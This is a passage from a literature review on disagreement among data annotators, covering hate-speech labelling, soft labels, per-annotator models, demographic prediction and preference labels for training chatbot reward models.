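Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, object to treating hate speech as subjective. They separate offence, which is a personal reaction, from hate, which they define by a society's norms and stereotypes. On their account, a post that relies on a sexist stereotype is sexist even if a reader does not mind it. An annotator who misses the stereotype is wrong, and a survey that gives that annotator's answer equal weight is misleading.

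This contradicts Röttger and colleagues, who hold that hate speech has no single objective truth. It also suggests that the groups in their experiment may have been answering different questions. Asking whether people "personally feel" that a post is hateful may measure offence, while asking whether it meets criteria measures hate.

Prescriptive guidelines can state the norm, but Cercas Curry and colleagues doubt that they can make up for missing experience. They cite research in which white annotators were much worse than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. They recommend recruiting people with relevant experience and labelling hate and offence separately, but concede that it may be impossible to find the right annotators for every post. Where such annotators are a minority on a panel, aggregation may also remove their view from the final label.

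### Asking the same person twice

A descriptive dataset is useful only if its labels reflect annotators' beliefs. One way to check this is to have the same annotators label the same items again. In *Consistency is Key*, which Hovy co-wrote, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) propose combining this check with agreement between annotators. If annotators disagree with one another but are each consistent, they probably hold different opinions. If they also contradict themselves, the text may be ambiguous or difficult, or the annotation may be poor.

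They tested the idea on 50 disputed items from each of four tasks, and 16 crowd workers labelled everything twice, two weeks apart.

| Task | Agreement between people | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Is the post offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does the expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
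| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

The two columns are surprisingly close. Suppose that each annotator has some fixed probability $p$ of calling a given post offensive whenever they see it, and answers independently each time. Then, averaged over annotators,

$$\text{disagreement between people} = \text{disagreement with oneself} + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ measures how much the probability varies from person to person. For offensive posts, the two rates of disagreement are 31.7% and 25.6%. On these assumptions, lasting differences between people account for only about 6 of the 31.7 points, and the rest comes from people who waver. The sample was small and the items were unusually contentious, so the exact split is uncertain. Still, it is a warning against reading every split vote as a clash of beliefs.

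The proposed method for sorting the causes did not work. Two researchers labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but they often disagreed (kappas between 0.02 and 0.47). Their final labels had no significant relationship to how consistently the crowd workers had answered. Few researchers collect the necessary data. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found only 56 that reported annotators' agreement with themselves.

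Asking annotators for reasons may work better. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators judge whether one sentence followed from another in 500 cases and explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the annotators reviewed all the explanations, including their own, without names attached. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation. Of the 878 distinct labels, 129 were errors, but the cases still had 1.5 acceptable labels each on average. The method is slow, taking about 41 hours per annotator, and seeing other people's reasons may have changed some annotators' minds.

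### Perspectivism and evaluation

Perspectivists want to preserve the differences that survive such checks. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, a survey by Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), distinguishes a weak form of perspectivism, in which researchers collect and publish every annotator's labels, from a strong form, in which they also use those labels to train or test models. It classes perspectivist annotation as descriptive. More than half of the datasets surveyed concern hate speech and other undesirable language.

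Basile and colleagues made the case for changing how researchers test models. Many researchers who trained models on disagreement still scored them against a single gold label. Basile and colleagues also reject the alternative of testing only on texts that everyone agrees about, because it raises scores by hiding how hard the task is. One option they discuss is to compare a model's probabilities with the annotators' votes, using a measure called cross-entropy:

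$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of annotators who chose label $k$, and $q_k$ is the model's probability for it. Lower scores are better. If 60% of annotators call a post hateful, a model that gives "hateful" a probability of 0.6 scores 0.67, while one that gives it 0.99 scores 1.85. Both models would be correct if they were judged against the majority label.

In a 2021 competition on language and image datasets, models that took disagreement into account had the best cross-entropy in nearly every case. That is encouraging but unsurprising, since models score well on cross-entropy by matching the spread of votes. Matching the spread is useful only if the spread itself is meaningful, and with five annotators per post it is a rough estimate of what a population thinks and includes the annotators' mistakes and wavering. Frenda and colleagues found few papers on perspectivist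 evaluation and called for more.

Hovy co-wrote both the evaluation paper and the one on the two approaches, but the papers differ in emphasis. Basile and colleagues call the assumption of a single truth a gross oversimplification and want researchers to embrace disagreement in evaluation. Röttger and colleagues agree that aggregation defeats the purpose of descriptive data, but they allow a single label when someone needs a model to behave in a specified way. For example, a company can measure how often its classifier follows its content policy by testing it against one label per post, without claiming that the policy is the truth about hate speech.

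## Whose views a model learns from its labels

Even if a dataset keeps every annotator's label, a classifier may learn only the majority's view, depending on how researchers use the labels in training. Suppose five annotators label a post, and three call it hateful while two do not. Researchers usually take the majority vote and train the classifier on "hateful", so the two dissenters have no influence on what it learns from that post. MACE might choose the dissenters' label if their trust scores were high enough, but it would also produce a single label, and the other three annotators would lose their influence instead.

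### Smaller penalties for contested mistakes

During training, a loss function gives each wrong prediction a penalty, which determines how far the program adjusts its weights. Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014), in *Learning part-of-speech taggers with inter-annotator agreement loss*, kept a single correct label for each word but reduced the penalty for mistakes that people also make. They had two annotators label 500 Twitter posts and calculated the probability, *P*, that the annotators would confuse each pair of word classes. When the program confused the same two classes, it multiplied its adjustment by 1 − *P*. It therefore adjusted its weights less after mistaking a particle for a preposition than after mistaking a noun for a verb.

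On three test sets from outside the training data, this raised accuracy by 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points. The program still learns the gold label, but less firmly where annotators tend to disagree. The discount depends on the pair of classes, not on the particular text. Hate speech labelling usually has one pair, "hateful" and "not hateful", so every mistake would get the same discount and the method would have no effect.

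### Soft labels

Soft labels include the dissenters' answers in the training target. For the post with the three-to-two split, the target is 0.6 for "hateful" and 0.4 for "not hateful". Cross-entropy, which Basile and colleagues discuss as a way of testing models, can also serve as the training penalty. Here is what two possible predictions would cost:

| Training target | Classifier gives "hateful" 0.95 | Classifier gives "hateful" 0.6 |
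|---|---|---|
| Hard label: "hateful" | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Soft label: 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.23 | 0.67 |

With the hard label, the penalty keeps falling as the predicted probability of "hateful" approaches 1, so training pushes the classifier toward certainty. The penalty is lowest at 0.6 when the soft label is used. Showing the classifier the post five times, once with each annotator's label, has the same effect on average. The average penalty for predicting 0.95 is then (3 × 0.05 + 2 × 3.00) / 5, which is again 1.23.

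The practical effect of the dissent depends on how people use the probability. A company that removes every post scoring above 0.5 will remove this one, just as it would have after a majority vote. But if the company sends every post scoring between 0.3 and 0.7 to a human moderator, the two dissenters have changed the outcome.

A soft label also covers only the views that someone on the panel expressed. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021), a survey Hovy co-wrote, gives the example of a word that experts classed as a determiner. Of five crowd workers, two chose preposition and one each chose noun, pronoun and adjective. If the soft label records only these shares, the experts' answer gets a probability of zero. Uma and colleagues also tried a formula that gives every unchosen label a small probability, in this case 0.04.

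In *Beyond Black & White*, Fornaciari, Plank, Hovy and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict the gold label and the soft label at once, adding the penalties for the two predictions. Accuracy rose from 85.7% to as much as 86.8% on tagging parts of speech, and from 73.6% to as much as 77.1% on judging whether a stem belongs to a word.

The gold labels did not match the crowd's majority vote, so the soft labels might have helped simply by adding a second source of information. To check, Fornaciari and colleagues replaced the gold labels in training with the crowd's majority vote. Soft labels still raised accuracy on both tasks, which suggests that the annotators' disagreement contains information that the majority vote loses. The gain on stems is less certain, because F1 fell by one to two points in this version. In both versions, the researchers scored the network on the gold label,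 so the dissenters' answers mattered only as far as they helped it predict that label.

The survey by Uma and colleagues compared many training methods on six datasets. Soft labels did best where many good annotators had labelled each item, as in an image dataset with about 50 labels per picture. On that dataset, training on soft labels beat training on gold labels even when the researchers scored the results against gold labels. With fewer or weaker labels, combining gold and soft labels generally gave the best accuracy. Dropping the disputed items usually made results worse, lowering F1 by 12 points on part-of-speech tagging.

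On one dataset, the best training method depended on whose labels the classifiers were scored against. The dataset had only about 2.5 labels per photograph and overlapping categories such as "street" and "tall building". Classifiers trained on the experts' labels were more than 10 points more accurate against those labels than classifiers trained only on soft labels from the crowd, but much worse at matching how the crowd had split.

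These results are only indirect evidence about hate speech, because none of the six datasets involved differences of opinion. On the three datasets with yes-or-no labels, soft labels were no more accurate than aggregated ones, and Uma and colleagues suggest that a classifier may do better to commit to one answer in such tasks. One of the three came from the Phrase Detectives game, where much of the disagreement was error and training on MACE's single labels worked equally well. A more recent image study, *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), also found that soft labels helped more for more ambiguous images.

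In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, a newer comparison published in *Computational Linguistics*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) found that training on soft labels, or on every annotator's label separately, worked best across their measures. It is unsurprising that both methods did well, since they impose the same average penalty. The same researchers reported in *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* (2025) that training on label variation made models fairer than training on majority votes, but only in certain configurations.

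### A separate output for each annotator

A soft label of 0.6 does not record which annotators disagreed. If the same two annotators disagree with the rest on every post about religion, a classifier trained on soft labels can learn that such posts are divisive, but not that the same two people are in the minority each time.

Researchers can keep that information by predicting each annotator's label separately. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes three designs that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues introduced in 2022. The first trains a separate model for each annotator, and the second predicts all the annotators' labels as one list. The third uses one shared language model to turn the text into numbers, but gives each annotator a final layer that learns only from that person's labels. Annotators whose sincere disagreement would give them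 a low trust score in MACE also get their own layer.

If the system needs one answer, someone still has to combine the predictions. In a system by Gordon and colleagues, the user picks a "jury" of annotators and the model predicts its verdict, so the user has to decide openly whose views count.

The main difficulty is a shortage of labels. In one widely used emotion dataset, some annotators labelled 4,800 texts and others as few as three, too few to learn anyone's views. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, therefore grouped annotators by how often they agreed with one another, sorting eleven annotators of Nigerian Pidgin posts into three groups, for example. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, modelling the groups worked better than either majority voting or modelling each person. But Belay and colleagues scored the results against majority labels, so the study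 does not show that the method represents minorities better. The method also takes a majority vote within each group, which can discard a dissenter's labels.

With enough labels, individual annotators do show consistent habits. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) used Weber-Genzel and colleagues' dataset, in which four annotators explained their labels, to train a program to identify who had written a given label and explanation. It was right 57% of the time from a single example and 96% of the time from the average of 50, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from writing style, since one annotator wrote longer explanations than the rest, but the annotators also differed in how often they chose each label.

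### Whether groups can stand in for people

Most people a system affects never label data for it. If labels depended strongly on age or gender, researchers could use the labels of a few members of a group to predict how the rest would label.

The danger is the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Suppose that 60% of women and 50% of men consider a comment toxic. The difference is real, but a program that predicts "toxic" for every woman will be wrong about 40% of them. If the panel has equal numbers of men and women, gender accounts for this share of the variance in the labels:

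$$\frac{0.05^2}{0.55 \times 0.45} \approx 0.01$$

The other 99% lies between people of the same gender.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, including Hovy, tested whether group information improves predictions about individuals. They used 111,780 toxicity labels that 5,002 American annotators had given to 22,360 online comments. They started with a model that had a separate layer for each annotator. They then added a layer for each group, based on gender, age, education or sexual orientation, one attribute at a time. As a control, they shuffled the annotators among the groups, which kept the model the same size but made the groups meaningless.

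The model with real groups did not do significantly better than the model without groups or the one with shuffled groups. For women, the F1 scores were 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled ones. The test was weak for small groups, such as the 23 non-binary annotators, whose scores varied by several points from run to run. The model had also seen other labels by the same annotators, up to about 17 each on average. The result therefore shows that group information adds little once a model has a person's own labels, but leaves open whether it helps when those labels are missing.

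Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, again including Hovy, took up that question in *Beyond Demographics* (2025). They collected 147,297 labels from five tasks in which annotators had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained versions of the language model Llama 3 8B to predict each annotator's rating. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number for the annotator, or both.

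When the model had seen other ratings by the same annotators, the four attributes improved its predictions a little and the number improved them much more. Adding the attributes to the number made no real difference. When the annotators were new, none of these additions gave noticeably better predictions than the text alone. The number could not help with annotators the model had never seen, but the attributes should have helped if the model had learned how they relate to ratings.

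The small gain from attributes came mostly from annotators whose combination of attributes was unique in the data, so the attributes identified them just as an ID number would. Annotators who shared a common profile showed no consistent gain. Because the later study combined four attributes, this finding also weakens one explanation for the 2023 result, that single attributes were too coarse.

These findings are compatible with real differences between groups. The 2023 paper cites evidence that annotators from some groups, such as LGBTQ people, tend to find attacks on their own group more toxic than others do. Its dataset covered toxicity in general, and Orlikowski and colleagues expect group information to help more when the texts target the groups included in the model. Other studies conflict with theirs. In work by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, demographic information improved predictions,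 while annotators' identification numbers made them worse than predictions from the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the datasets and model designs may explain the difference, but the question remains open.

Later evidence mostly favours using a person's own record to predict their judgements. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) predicted how Reddit users would judge other people's behaviour. Demographic facts that users had mentioned helped more than other kinds of personal information, but five of the user's earlier comments, chosen for their similarity, helped even more. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that when language models receive only a description of a person, adding more attributes can reduce their agreement with humans. A developer who wants to know what young men in Lagos find offensive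 would therefore do better to ask some of them than to tell a model to answer like one.

### Chatbots and merged preferences

The same choices arise when companies train chatbots on human preferences. Annotators compare two answers to a question, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. A common version of the reward model turns the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ into a probability that people prefer answer A:

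$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If three of five annotators prefer answer A to answer B and the dataset records only "A is better", training keeps pushing the two answers' scores further apart, as it would after a unanimous vote. With a soft label of 0.6, the loss is lowest when A scores ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, higher than B. The chatbot would still lean towards A, but less strongly.

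Xu and colleagues argue that merging preference labels in this way creates an "artificial consensus". They cite research in which training on merged labels rewarded models for decisive choices as much when annotators had disagreed as when they had agreed. They want developers to recruit annotators as carefully as survey researchers recruit respondents, and to publish each annotator's labels. Outsiders often cannot tell whose preferences a chatbot has learned. According to an analysis they cite, developers of major models almost stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

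Their more unusual claim is that human label variation is worth preserving for its own sake, because it reflects the range of human values. The claim does not depend on soft labels making models more accurate, so mixed results like those of Uma and colleagues would not count against it. But it leaves open how much weight each view should get. Some sincere labels rest on stereotypes, and a chatbot that has to answer a question cannot give every annotator's preferred answer.

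Developers now also use language models to produce preference labels, which could remove disagreement before anyone can record it. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan, Hovy and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how annotators would split on hate speech, emotions and chatbot answers. They compared reasoning models, which are trained on problems with one checkable answer, with ordinary chat models built from the same base.

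The reasoning models came closer to the real split in only 18% of the comparisons on the texts that divided annotators most, but in 62% on a random sample, where annotators agreed more often. Training on problems with a single right answer may make a model worse at detecting when people hold different views. Giving the models five worked examples often helped with hate speech but made predictions of chatbot preferences worse. The reasoning models were from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which is well behind current models, so newer ones may do better.

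Models' own labels also agree more with some groups of annotators than with others. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models' content moderation labels with those of annotators from different regions, ages and genders. In most of its tests, the models were closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. But when the comparison used a single dataset throughout, the closest groups varied from model to model.

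### The case for a written standard

A developer can instead write down how a chatbot should behave and train it to follow that description. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The constitution mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, with firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

Röttger and colleagues' point about datasets, that outsiders can object to written guidelines, also applies here. Outsiders can't object in the same way to thousands of merged votes by annotators they know nothing about. A written standard can also protect a minority that would usually be outvoted, if the people who write it choose to do so.

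That choice is also the main weakness, because the company decides what the standard says, and critics can object to it but can't change it. A written standard also still has to be interpreted. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, annotators given only a one-sentence definition relied on their own opinions. A model applying a general principle to a hard case may similarly rely on whatever views it absorbed from the rest of its training data, including preference labels.

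Xu and colleagues accept that some situations require one decision. They point to courts, which issue a single binding ruling but also publish dissenting opinions. A chatbot developer could similarly ask a broad panel about each part of its standard and publish the results, so people could see whose views it had overruled.
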